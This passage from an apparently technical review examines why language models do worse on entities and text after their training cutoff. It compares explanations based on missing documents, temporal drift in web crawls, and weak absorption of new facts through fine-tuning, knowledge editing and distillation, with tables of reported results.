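None of these curves covers entities that the model has never read about. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents, because a count of zero usually meant that the entity linking had failed. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the counting for newer models and also left out the zeros, partly because zero has no logarithm. The formula from Smith and colleagues still gives the model with 405 billion weights a score of 0.21 when a topic has a single published work, but it gives no score when there are none.

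The limited evidence suggests that going from a few documents about an entity to none makes little difference. When Kandpal and colleagues removed the documents for questions that had only a few, accuracy barely changed because it was already poor. Ye and colleagues also found only a small difference between entities mentioned once and current events. Much of a new entity's disadvantage therefore seems to be shared by any obscure entity.

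Models may fail to recognize a name even if their training data mentions it a few times. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* introduced a recognition score called NameRank. Each of 36 models is given a name and a short description, such as a person's job and field, and is asked for more information. Another model judges the answers, and NameRank is the share that contain at least one specific, true fact that was not in the description. It is about 0.01 for invented people, 0.40 for a sample of working researchers and 0.92 for well-known machine-learning methods.

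The technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, came out in December 2024, in the middle of the range of cutoffs, so its author list is a useful test. Models with earlier cutoffs recognised 1% of the listed authors on average, and models with later cutoffs recognised 12%. For a similar author list in a document about GPT-5, the figures were 5% and 4%. The paper concludes that appearing in training text is far from enough, and that a name has to pass a threshold before models recognise it.

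One complication is that newer models recognise almost everyone better. Between models with cutoffs a year apart, average recognition rose by 0.30 for computer science professors and by 0.23 for the group that includes Geoffrey Hinton. All 36 models recognise Hinton, so his own score could not rise and the increase came from others in the group. The newer models may be better at recalling old facts, or just more willing to state them.

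The paper corrects for this by comparing the authors with groups whose recognition should not depend on the date. The DeepSeek authors gained 0.11 and the comparison groups 0.35, so the paper finds no benefit from the report's publication. The comparison seems unfair, because the comparison groups include many moderately famous names, which a better model can easily start to recognise, while recognition of very obscure names improves slowly in any case. Gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, another obscure group, gained only 0.07 per year. The results do show that being one of many listed authors adds little to recognition, but they don't establish a sharp threshold.

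### Missing facts or unfamiliar names

If missing information is the problem, a model should do about as well on rare entities as on common ones when given the relevant text. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained each answer, and the models then did slightly better on rare facts than on common ones. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in 100 documents with invented ones and asked a recent model, OLMo 3, questions about the documents. The drop in accuracy had no clear relation to how often the original names occurred in the training text. An unfamiliar name therefore does not seem to be much of an obstacle in itself.

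Onoe and colleagues tested three models, and only T5 did best on popular entities. This result fits the explanation less well, though the sentences about popular entities may just have been harder.

### What a model can infer from a new name

A model may still be able to predict many facts about an entity that its training text never mentions. In January 2020 nobody had written much about the 2021 Tour de France, but a model trained on text about earlier Tours could have predicted from the name that it would be a cycling race in France, that it would last about three weeks, and that the leader would wear a yellow jersey.

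Threads, the social network that Meta launched in 2023, is the opposite case. To a model trained before then, the name suggests sewing, or perhaps computing. The table compares hypothetical models trained before and after each event. The probabilities are made up, but they show how much the cost of not having read about something can vary:

| Sentence, with the hidden word in brackets | Probability before | Probability after | Extra surprise before, in nats |
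|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 Tour de France was a [cycling] race | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Threads is a [social] network | 0.01 | 0.80 | 4.38 |
| The spectator who caused the crash was holding a [sign] | 0.05 | 0.80 | 2.77 |

The earlier model's training data contained no documents about either the 2021 race or the social network, yet its performance drops very little on the first sentence and a great deal on the second. The number of documents about each entity therefore can't explain the difference. Performance on the first sentence depends on the number of documents about the Tour in general.

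NameRank gives limited direct evidence. Invented scientific papers scored 0.06, compared with about 0.01 for invented people, because a descriptive title lets a model guess what a paper is about. NameRank included only four invented papers, so the 0.06 figure is uncertain.

An entity's name can also lead a model to the wrong prediction. The 2020 Summer Olympics took place in 2021 because of the pandemic. A model trained on text up to 2019 would put nearly all its probability on 2020, and would do worse than a model that had read nothing about the Olympics and spread its probability over several years.

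People also write about new entities differently from rare ones. Writers who mention an obscure cyclist will usually explain who he is, but those who mentioned COVID-19 in 2021 could assume that readers knew what it was. A model may have read equally little about both, but the text about the cyclist gives it more of the information it needs. If this is common, famous new entities should be harder to predict than the comparison with rare ones suggests.

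### Facts that nobody could have predicted

The third sentence in the table refers to a real crash on the first stage of the 2021 Tour. A spectator stepped into the road holding a cardboard sign, a rider hit it, and much of the field fell. Knowing all about cycling would not have helped a model predict this. Even the best forecaster, told only that a spectator had caused a crash with something in their hand, would have had to spread the probability over signs, flags, phones, cameras and dog leads.

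If that forecaster gave "sign" a probability of 0.05, the surprise was 3.00 nats, and no model trained before the race could reliably have done better. A model trained afterwards can do better because it has read the reports. This part of the gap comes from not having read about the event, but it doesn't measure how well the model handles unfamiliar names.

Telling the earlier model that Threads is an online service on which people post short messages would remove most of the surprise at the word "social", but telling it that the 2021 Tour de France was a cycling race would not make "sign" any less surprising in the sentence about the crash. Onoe and colleagues found that definitions lowered perplexity most for new entities, so some of the gap they measured probably came from missing information that a definition can supply. But their test sentences come from encyclopedia articles, which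 tend to record what was notable about an event, often something nobody expected.

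## The second explanation: the language and subjects of text have changed

News reports from 2020 name a new disease, but they also use words such as "lockdown" and "masks" much more than reports from 2015 did. A model trained in 2019 had seen these words many times, but less often and in other contexts. Writing styles, page layouts and popular subjects also change. If this temporal drift accounts for most of the gap, post-cutoff entities are only the most visible part of a wider change in text.

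The argument for this view is that new names are rare, so small increases in loss on ordinary tokens can add up to more than large increases on the names. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one token in 100 belongs to a new name and an outdated model's loss is 3 nats higher on that token and 0.05 nats higher on each of the other 99. The names then raise the average loss by 0.03 nats and the ordinary tokens raise it by about 0.05, even though the increase on any single ordinary token is too small to notice.

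### A control model that has read recent text

*Mind the Gap* compared two models, each with 287 million weights, on the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019. The researchers trained the first on all the text they had up to September 2017. They trained the second, the *control model*, on the same amount of text, but included text from the test period. To choose this text, they started with the newest documents, left out the test documents, and worked backwards until they had enough.

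A month with difficult articles raises the perplexity of both models, so the ratio between the two shows what the older training text costs.

| Text | Control model | Trained to September 2017 | Increase | Share of control's text from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| arXiv abstracts (scientific papers) | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

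The increases correspond to 0.06, 0.15 and 0.08 nats per word, averaged over all the words in ordinary articles. Onoe and colleagues found larger differences, 0.18 to 0.31 nats per token, but only on words close to the name of a new entity.

These perplexities are per word because each model had its own tokenizer, built from its own training text. The control model may still have a small advantage if its tokenizer has a single token for a name that the older tokenizer splits into pieces.

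The last column of the table gives the share of the control model's text that came from the test period, which affects how to read the other columns. In the smaller news collection, that share was only 6.3%, so the 6.3% increase in perplexity (the match is a coincidence) reflects missing a fairly small amount of recent text, not the full effect of being out of date. The researchers think the larger news collection had a larger increase because its control model had read much more text from the test period. That is plausible, but three collections that differ in many other ways can't establish it.

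The increase grew over the two test years in all three collections. The researchers found the same pattern for five earlier test periods, and the gap kept widening as they moved the end of the training text back to September 2012. In German news, perplexity rose from 26.79 to 30.87, or 15%. (A larger model fell behind just as fast, and continual updates on new articles slowed the decline without stopping it.)

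### Which words and subjects change fastest

When the researchers separated the words by part of speech, the outdated model fell behind fastest on proper nouns and numbers. It probably did worse on numbers partly because articles often mention the current year. But common nouns contributed most to the overall growth of this gap, because there are so many more of them.

Even some of the proper nouns name entities that existed before the cutoff. The researchers give the examples "Bolsonaro", "Pompeo" and "Khashoggi". All three men had been in public life for years before the cutoff, but their place in the news changed when Jair Bolsonaro became president of Brazil, Mike Pompeo became US secretary of state, and Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The model also did badly on "BlackLivesMatter", the name of a movement that began in 2013 but that people later discussed differently.

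By a rough calculation, new words can contribute only a little directly. The 287 emerging new words in the smaller news collection occur about 88,000 times in the test documents, which is roughly 0.7% of all words at about 550 words per document. The outdated model's surprise on them was 1.6 nats above its average for all words. If these words are at least as hard for the control model to predict as an average word, which seems a safe assumption, they account for at most 0.01 of the 0.06 nats, or about a sixth. This estimate leaves out rarer new words and the effect of new names on the words around them, and that effect could be large.

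The researchers also used an algorithm to group words that tend to occur together into topics. Perplexity rose faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle. Both explanations predict this, since politics and sport keep introducing new people and events, as well as new things to say about old ones.

A comparison by Li and colleagues supports drift more clearly. They trained seven models with 3 billion weights on web crawls that ended at different dates between May 2013 and July 2024. They then measured how much worse the earlier models did than the July 2024 model on text from later months. On average, the loss was 0.163 nats per token higher on web pages in general, 0.107 on news sites and 0.066 on Wikipedia. News presumably mentions the most new entities, so if they caused most of the gap, the increase should have been largest on news sites. The earlier models also trained on fewer tokens,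 which probably makes all three figures too high, but it is not obvious why that would change their order.

Results for software fit the first explanation better. The loss was 0.196 nats higher on the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, but only 0.015 nats higher on the documentation of NumPy, which dates from 1995. A young library's documentation contains the names of many functions that did not exist a few years earlier.

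### A separate model for every year

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) studied drift over a longer period, using three public collections of training text: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. All three come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but their developers filtered the pages differently. The collections all begin in 2013 and end in 2025, 2022 and 2024, respectively.

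They first measured the text itself. In all three collections, documents became longer and more compressible over the years. The mixes of parts of speech and of subjects moved further from those of 2013 almost every year.

Thomas and colleagues also used a language model to turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the lists for each year. This average moved steadily away from its 2013 position. Within a single collection, it moved about as far in a decade as the distance between the 2013 averages of DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, two training collections that different teams built.

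To find out whether this matters for prediction, they trained a new model on each year of each collection. Every model has 411 million weights and trained on 8.2 billion tokens, with the same tokenizer and settings. They then tested the models on text from every year and calculated the *excess loss*:

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

Here $L(s,t)$ is the average surprise per token on text from year $t$ for the model trained on year $s$, and $L(t,t)$ is the same average for the model trained on year $t$. For example, if the 2016 model averages 3.10 nats per token on text from 2020 and the 2020 model averages 3.00 (both numbers are made up), the excess loss is 0.10 nats, and the 2016 model's perplexity is about 10.5% higher than the 2020 model's.

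Subtracting $L(t,t)$ corrects for the difficulty of the test year's text, as the control model does in *Mind the Gap*. The model used for $L(t,t)$ is a stricter comparison because all its training text comes from the test year.

In all three collections, excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years moved apart. Gradual drift would produce this smooth growth, but so would the gradual accumulation of new entities, since text from five years after the cutoff mentions more of them than text from one year after it. Under the first explanation, loss should rise suddenly only for sentences about new entities, as in the test by Onoe and colleagues, and not for web text as a whole.

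### Later text is harder to predict than earlier text

For each pair of years, Thomas and colleagues tested the earlier year's model on the later year's text and the later year's model on the earlier year's text. Excess loss was higher when the text was newer than the model's training data. For example, a model trained on text from 2014 would have higher excess loss on text from 2020 than a model trained on text from 2020 would have on text from 2014.

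Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, had found a similar asymmetry. They trained four models with 1.5 billion weights on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then trained each model further on five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific text, and tested it on examples from different years. Performance fell when the test examples were older or newer than the model's web text, and fell more steeply when they were newer. The 2022 model did worse than earlier ones on examples from the Obama years. Each year between the web text and the test examples lowered performance by about 0.4 points on average, even when the further training used examples from the same year as the test examples.

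Testing a model on text older than its training data is useful because it largely removes new entities. Text from 2020 can mention almost anyone who was in the news in 2014, so if a model trained on it still does worse on 2014 text than a model trained on text from that year, something other than new names must be responsible. Part of the gap comes from changes in style and subject, but part may still come from missing knowledge, since few people in 2020 were writing about the minor events of 2014.

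The asymmetry suggests that new information matters too, since text from 2020 can refer to events in 2014 but not the reverse. If writers had only swapped one set of habits for another, with nothing carried over, there would be no clear reason for one direction to be harder.

The asymmetry also has a more mundane cause. Common Crawl dates a page by when its software collected it, not by when someone wrote it. A page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s, as Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DatedGPT*, their paper on a series of twelve models with yearly cutoffs. The 2020 crawl therefore contains many older pages in their original style, whereas the 2014 crawl contains nothing written later. This would make the past easier for a model to predict than the future, even if no new entities had appeared. It also means that neighbouring years of a crawl share much of their text,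 so measurements by crawl year probably understate how fast new writing changes.

### Changes in what the crawlers collect

Some of the measured drift comes from changes in which websites were crawled, rather than from world events or changes in how people write. Thomas and colleagues found that the mix of subjects changed most sharply in 2017, when the number of websites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two collections. Common Crawl had just extended its coverage to pages within two links of the million most popular sites. This wider coverage alone would make a model trained on the 2016 crawl do worse on the 2018 crawl.

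The change in the crawler's coverage weakens the comparison between news and general web text. Li and colleagues found that the shares of news and Wikipedia pages in their crawls also dropped sharply in 2017. A change in the mix of websites makes general web text harder to predict, but it has much less effect on a test that contains only news sites. The higher loss on general web text may therefore come partly from the crawler's new coverage.

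Their results for mathematics show that the mix can matter. On answers from a mathematics forum, models trained on older crawls did slightly better (by 0.022 nats) on later months than the July 2024 model, despite having less training text. Crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful for this subject, presumably because newer crawls contain less mathematics.

Text written by language models is another cause of the drift. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector for machine-written text on FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. The estimated share of such text was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply, as did the frequency of four typical phrases, including "delve" and "rich tapestry". These detectors make many mistakes, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise. The other changes began long before 2022, so machine-written text can only have accelerated the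 drift in recent years.

They also checked whether the developers' quality filters had caused the drift by selecting different kinds of pages in different years. The average quality scores in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline hardly changed, and the mix of quality levels in Nemotron-CC changed noticeably only in its last two years. Filtering alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the drift.

Text has also changed in smaller ways. Longpre and colleagues found that newer web text contains a growing share of characters outside the basic English set, perhaps because of emojis, typographic punctuation or text in other languages. Li and colleagues mention changes in page formatting. These changes can affect average loss because every token counts equally towards it, whether it is part of a menu, a cookie notice or a president's name.

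### New subjects arrive with new names

The main objection to the drift explanation is that drift and new entities are hard to separate. For example, "lockdown" became common in 2020 because of COVID-19. If an outdated model gives the word too low a probability, the cause could be the change in vocabulary or the lack of information about the disease in its training data. A control model can't separate these causes because its training text contains both the new vocabulary and the facts about the disease.

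If the language had changed a lot, outdated models should also be worse at reading new articles. *Mind the Gap* tested this with questions about news articles from 2009, with the article included in the prompt. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and one trained on text up to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a year is a short time, and a model can often copy the answer from the article without predicting its style well.

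A better way to separate the two is to hold the style fixed and vary only the events. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) does this with Classical Chinese, which changed slowly as a written language. Its model has 983 million weights and was trained on books identified as written before 1840. Liu tested it on the annals of the Qing dynasty, a year-by-year history of events from 1645 to 1911 that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. Each score is the model's surprise per character divided by a modern model's surprise per character on the same passages.

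This relative surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For four other modern models the ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01. When Liu used only chapters that a single compiler had drafted, the ratio was 1.40, so differences between writers do not explain the increase.

Liu then trained smaller models, with 294 million weights, to test the effect of adding later sources. Adding court records and other books from after the cutoff, equal to 2.7% of the training text, lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The models with and without these additions did about equally well on events before the 1820s, when the added records begin, but their results diverged on later events. This is good evidence that a model can do worse on later events because its training text doesn't cover them, even when the style of the test text stays much the same.

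But style mattered too. Another of the small models was trained only on books labelled as earlier than the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644. Its surprise on events after 1840 was 17% higher than that of the model trained on books up to 1840, although neither model's training data covered those events. Liu attributes the difference to the 1840 model's exposure to official Qing prose.

The experiment has limits besides its unusual language. The annals draw heavily on court records, so a model trained on those records had already been trained on some of the same phrases and may have been repeating wording as well as using facts. The later chapters also differ from the earlier ones in both subjects and names, because the events after 1840 include wars with European powers and the arrival of railways.

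## The third explanation: models use new facts in a prompt but do not absorb them into their weights

Experiments since 2023 suggest that a lack of text is not the whole problem, because training a model on a good description of a new entity often fails to fix it. A model predicts other sentences about the entity much better when the description is in its prompt, but training the same model on the description may teach it little more than how to repeat the text. In that case, the model lacks *knowledge propagation*, the ability to draw new inferences from a fact that training has added to the weights.

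This could explain why a few mentions of an entity before the cutoff help so little, and it makes the gap harder to close later. It can't be the original cause of the gap for an entity that the training text never mentions, because there was nothing to absorb.

### One definition, used in two ways

Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, tested this directly, mostly with sentences from *Entity Cloze By Date*. The test has three steps:

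1. Choose an entity that the model has not read about, such as a wildfire of 2020, and take the first sentence of its Wikipedia article as its definition.
2. Either put the definition in the prompt, or train the model on the definition for a few steps and leave it out of the prompt. Further training of this kind, on a small amount of text, is known as *fine-tuning*.
3. Measure how well the model predicts hidden words in other sentences about the entity.

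The real-world set has 1,000 Wikipedia sentences about 208 entities from January 2020 to September 2021. The definition contains the hidden words for only 29 of these sentences.

The easy set has 152 sentences whose hidden words appear in the definition. In one, the Mangum Fire spreads towards Mangum Springs, and the hidden word is "Arizona". The definition places the fire in a national forest in Arizona, so the model only has to copy that word.

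The third set has 170 hand-written sentences with about ten answer options each. Given a definition of *Dracula* as a horror series, for example, the model should complete "Dracula makes me" with "scared". (It might manage this from the name alone.)

The results for GPT-Neo were:

| Condition | Real-world set, perplexity | Easy set, perplexity | Hand-written set, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.8 | 21.1 | 34.1% |
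| Fine-tuned on the definition | 36.8 | 12.1 | 57.7% |
| Definition in the prompt | 22.5 | 3.2 | 60.0% |
| Random definition in the prompt | 55.1 | 35.7 | 27.7% |

On the real-world set, fine-tuning lowered the average surprise by 0.05 nats per token, about 10% of the 0.54-nat reduction from putting the definition in the prompt. On the easy set, where the model only had to repeat the definition, fine-tuning lowered it by 0.56 nats, about 30% of the 1.89-nat reduction from the prompt.

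Two other models showed the same pattern on the real-world set. Fine-tuning lowered GPT2-XL's perplexity from 42.8 to 39.4, while putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 26.6. For T5, fine-tuning left perplexity unchanged at 17.0, while putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 12.4.

As in the 2022 test, random definitions made GPT-Neo worse but helped T5 slightly. On the easy set, T5 improved from 14.3 to 13.6 with either a random definition or the right one. This is odd because the right definition contains the hidden words.

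The benefit is also uneven, which the average doesn't show. Adding the definition to the prompt changed perplexity little for most sentences whose hidden words were not in the definition. Many of these sentences depend on facts that the definition doesn't contain. For example, knowing that Cravity is a South Korean boy band does not help much in predicting that a prize was "their first award".

On the hand-written set, fine-tuning on a definition worked almost as well as putting the definition in the prompt, so training can produce simple inferences. But 92 of the 170 answers appear in the definitions, and fine-tuning GPT-Neo on one entity lowered its accuracy on questions about other entities from 34.1% to 18.3%. Perhaps the training made the words of the definition more likely whatever the question was about.

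Onoe and colleagues used a learning rate more than 100 times higher for the hand-written set than for the real-world set, so weaker training might explain the poor result on real-world sentences. But when they trained harder on a sample of the definitions that went with those sentences, perplexity got worse. Training directly on the test sentences lowered perplexity sharply, so the weights could store the missing words.

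### Repeating a fact and inferring from it

Suppose a model from before 2023 has to learn about Threads from the sentence "Threads is a social network that Meta launched in 2023". There are two ways to test it:

- To repeat the fact, it must complete "Threads is a social" with "network".
- To infer something from it, it must complete "Her photo on Threads got forty" with "likes".

When the prompt includes the definition, attention heads can find the earlier mention of "Threads" and copy information from the words around it to the place where the model makes its prediction. Later layers then combine "social network" with "photo" and "forty". Their weights already link social networks with likes, so no weights have to change.

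Fine-tuning on a definition trains the model only to predict the definition's tokens. It makes "social" more likely after "Threads is a" and "network" more likely after "social". A few training steps can do this by linking the phrase to its next word, without linking the name to the general idea of a social network. The model would then pass the first test but could still predict "stitches" in the second.

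The results fit this explanation. Fine-tuning helped mainly where the definition contained the hidden words. The models that Cohen and colleagues trained on placeholders could also read facts from the prompt without being able to recall stored ones, which suggests that these are separate skills.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides more direct evidence from inside fine-tuned models with seven to eight billion weights. Shi changed a fact, such as a person's citizenship, and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. To answer without writing out intermediate steps, a model must identify the country in its earlier layers and look up the head of state in its later ones.

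The models recalled the changed fact 97% to 100% of the time, but they answered about 30% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with slightly more than half when they used their original facts. In a quarter to a half of their errors, they named the new country instead of its head of state.

After fine-tuning, the models could output the new country, but their middle layers represented the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" almost as before. In one model, this representation was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before fine-tuning. When Shi replaced it with the model's own representation of the new country, accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 55%. The second step therefore still worked but had been receiving the wrong input.

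Shi also added a term to the training loss that pulls the representation of the phrase towards that of the new country. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose to between 62% and 71%, higher than with the original facts. But the best of the three models also lost 34% of its correct answers about the same kind of fact for other subjects, compared with 58% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Most of these tests changed facts about entities that the models already knew. A test with fictional people is closer to the case of new entities. Shi trained models on a link between each person and a real thing, such as the bridge where the person works, and then asked which city the bridge is in. Llama 3 answered 17% of these questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 49% with the extra loss term. It answered 67% correctly when the question named the real thing, such as the bridge.

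### Editing methods and unknown names

Knowledge-editing methods are meant to change one fact in a model's weights without affecting the rest. Onoe and colleagues tested two of them, MEND and ROME, on new entities. MEND uses small extra networks to turn the changes from fine-tuning into more targeted ones. ROME treats a feed-forward layer as a store of facts and rewrites the entry for a particular subject.

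Neither MEND nor ROME worked on the real-world set. MEND raised GPT-Neo's perplexity from 38.8 to 48.6, and ROME produced perplexities above 100 in GPT2-XL. ROME did better on the hand-written set, where it raised accuracy from 32.9% to 54.3%.

ROME needs each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and many definitions don't fit that form. A more basic difficulty is that the model has no entry for an unknown name. Onoe and colleagues edited a model so that the unknown Lawrence Palmer ran Apple. Apple gave the edit something familiar to connect to, and the model then described Palmer as the designer of the Macintosh. When they made him head of State Powers, a company that was also unknown, the edit had nothing familiar to connect to, and the model wrote that he was famous for a role in a television series.

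### Distillation from a model that sees the text

In distillation, one model learns to reproduce the probabilities of another. Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, used the same model in both roles:

1. A language model reads the definition of an entity and writes five short continuations.
2. A copy of the original model, called the teacher, reads each continuation with the definition in front of it and assigns probabilities to the tokens that follow the entity's name.
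3. The model in training, called the student, reads the continuation without the definition. Training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

Where the definition doesn't change the teacher's predictions, the teacher and student agree, and the student's weights hardly change. If the definition mentions Bangladesh, the teacher gives "Dhaka" a higher probability, and the student can learn this even though the definition never mentions Dhaka. Ordinary training on the definition doesn't provide this signal.

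They tested the method on entities from 2022. The table gives perplexity on the hidden words:

| Condition | GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion weights | Llama 2, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.0 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the definition | 28.5 | 9.0 |
| Fine-tuned on the definition and continuations | 28.9 | 8.9 |
| Distilled | 25.3 | 7.8 |
| Definition in the prompt | 21.9 | 7.2 |

Measured in nats, distillation achieved a little over half of the prompt's improvement in both models. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same continuations brought no such benefit, so the improvement came mainly from the teacher's probabilities rather than the extra text. GPT-3.5, a much stronger model, generated the continuations in this table, but distillation worked almost as well with continuations that GPT-Neo and Llama 2 generated themselves (26.0 and 8.0, respectively).

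To check that the student was learning about the right entity, Padmanabhan and colleagues gave the teacher the definition of a different entity. GPT-Neo's perplexity then rose to 33.6. Perplexity fell to 26.7 when the teacher had the right definition and the continuations were about other entities, with the right entity's name added to the front of each. The method also worked for up to 150 entities at once, although GPT-Neo then did somewhat worse on unrelated sentences. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, raised perplexity when it added more than 25 entities.

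Later training results come closer to those from putting the facts in the prompt. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia articles totaling about 200,000 tokens to teach Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters that occurred in 2025, after its training cutoff. They asked the model direct questions about the disasters and indirect ones, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

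| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Continued pretraining here means more training on the articles, with the usual next-token objective. The results look less bad under looser marking, which accepts incomplete answers if they contain no errors. The model then scored 37% on the direct questions.

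The largest difference in the table is between training on the articles and training on questions and answers made from them, even though both methods train the model to predict the next token. Models can therefore absorb new facts through ordinary training if the text has the right form. The comparison somewhat favours the question-and-answer text because the direct test questions have the same form, but training on that text also raised accuracy on the indirect questions to 80%.

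Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning on the questions and answers, and took about four times as long. Its results also depend on how well the model can already use a prompt. On a separate set of chemistry questions, it did worse than fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but better for models with 7 billion and 14 billion.

Self-distillation is inefficient partly because the student writes the training text. A student that has not been trained on anything about an earthquake soon produces generalities, and a teacher that has to continue them can add little. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) let the teacher write a token only where its probabilities differ sharply from the student's. On articles about disasters that happened after the model's cutoff, this matched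 the accuracy of training on student-written text with 38% fewer training tokens.

Researchers disagree about whether the student model should write its own training text. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training on the student's own text worked better on a task that involved using software tools. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) found the reverse on two sets of questions about documents. Student-written text was least efficient when a document contained information the student could not infer, such as random codes. Many facts about new entities also cannot be inferred, such as the one about the cardboard sign at the Tour de France.

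### Many rewordings of the same facts

Popular entities appear in thousands of documents, and Kandpal and colleagues found that recall of a fact improves steadily with the number of relevant documents. Fine-tuning on a one-sentence definition may therefore fail because it provides too little text, the same reason that models recall rare facts badly. If so, the third explanation is partly the same as the first.

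Training on many rewordings tests this explanation because it adds text without adding facts. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 200 Wikipedia passages in seven ways, including case studies, a discussion between two readers and a teacher's explanation. They asked Qwen2.5-7B 974 questions about the passages without showing it the passages. It answered 58.2% correctly after training on five rewrites of each passage, and 70.7% after training on 27.

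The largest run used 3,200 rewrites per passage, about 120 million tokens in total, or 4,000 times the length of the source. The passages come from a question set published in 2016, so the model had probably seen much of the material before. Facts about entities the model has never seen may need more rewrites to reach the same accuracy.

The kind of rewriting also matters. For *New News* (2025), Park, Zhang and Tanaka invented 75 news items and wrote 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and one question is to find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models with 3 to 32 billion weights answered most questions correctly with the news in the prompt, but did poorly when fine-tuned on it instead.

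Training on paraphrases helped little. Training on questions and answers that the model wrote with the news in its prompt worked best. In mathematics and coding, the larger models were almost as accurate after this training as they were with the news in the prompt. A considerable gap remained for discoveries, sports records and world events, which are more like encyclopedia facts about new entities. The method used 1,024 generated conversations for each news item, though most items are only a sentence long.

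Park and colleagues also found that the order of the training text can prevent learning. When they put the news item before the questions and answers in each training example, the models learned almost nothing from them, probably because the models could already predict the answers from the news item. The loss was therefore small, and training hardly changed the weights.

Ordinary articles have a similar structure. They usually introduce an entity and then say more about it, so the copying that makes a new name easier to predict at its second mention may also reduce what the model learns from the rest of the article. This is a guess about pretraining, because the experiment covered only fine-tuning on short conversations.

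### Side effects and larger models

One method avoids this problem by hiding the earlier part of a document from the student model. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) give the teacher model a sentence and everything before it in the document, while the student gets only the sentence. The student must match the teacher's probabilities, so it has to store what the earlier sentences contained. The method doesn't require generating new text, so it takes less compute than most other forms of distillation.

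In their experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on a collection of documents also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's scores for following instructions by nearly 15 percentage points and for mathematics by more than 25. When they trained it on the split documents instead, both losses were below 5 points, and the model learned more of the new material. The skills that declined most were those developers had added after pretraining, by training the model to follow instructions and reason. Developers who want to add new entities to a finished model therefore have to protect these skills or repeat part of that later training.

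Making a model larger is not enough for it to absorb facts well. When Shi doubled model size from 7 billion to 14 billion weights, accuracy on two-step questions after ordinary fine-tuning rose only from 30% to 38%. With the extra loss term, the larger model reached 78%. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) also found that training on plain text only marginally improved results on questions that combine several facts.

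Better training methods do seem to work on larger models. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports tests of one such method on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1-70B. The method places each new fact in a background story, generates questions that require several steps of reasoning, and trains the model to match a teacher model's answers. Both models became substantially better at using the new facts to answer such questions. They are probably still far smaller than the leading models of 2026, whose developers have published little about how well those models absorb individual facts.

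## How much of the gap belongs to the entity and how much to the text around it

Hiding an entity's name is a simple way to test the first two explanations. If models do worse on new entities because they have read nothing about them, hiding the name should remove most of the gap, since the model can no longer use what it learned about the old ones either. If they do worse because the rest of the text has changed, the gap should remain. In *Entity Cloze By Date*, Onoe and colleagues scored each sentence with the name and again with "the entity" in its place. They did not calculate how much of the gap remains when the name is hidden, so the gaps in nats below are newly calculated from their perplexities.

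### The gap with and without the name

With the name present, T5's gap between entities from 2017–2019 and those from 2020–2021 is ln(19.43/15.39), or 0.23 nats per token. With the name replaced, it is ln(26.69/22.35), or 0.18. The same calculation for all three models and all four versions of the sentences gives:

| Model | Original | Name replaced | Random definition added | Own definition added |
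|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| BART | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

When the entity's name is removed, about three quarters of the gap remains in T5, four fifths in BART and one third in GPT-Neo. At face value, the surrounding text accounts for most of the gap in T5 and BART.

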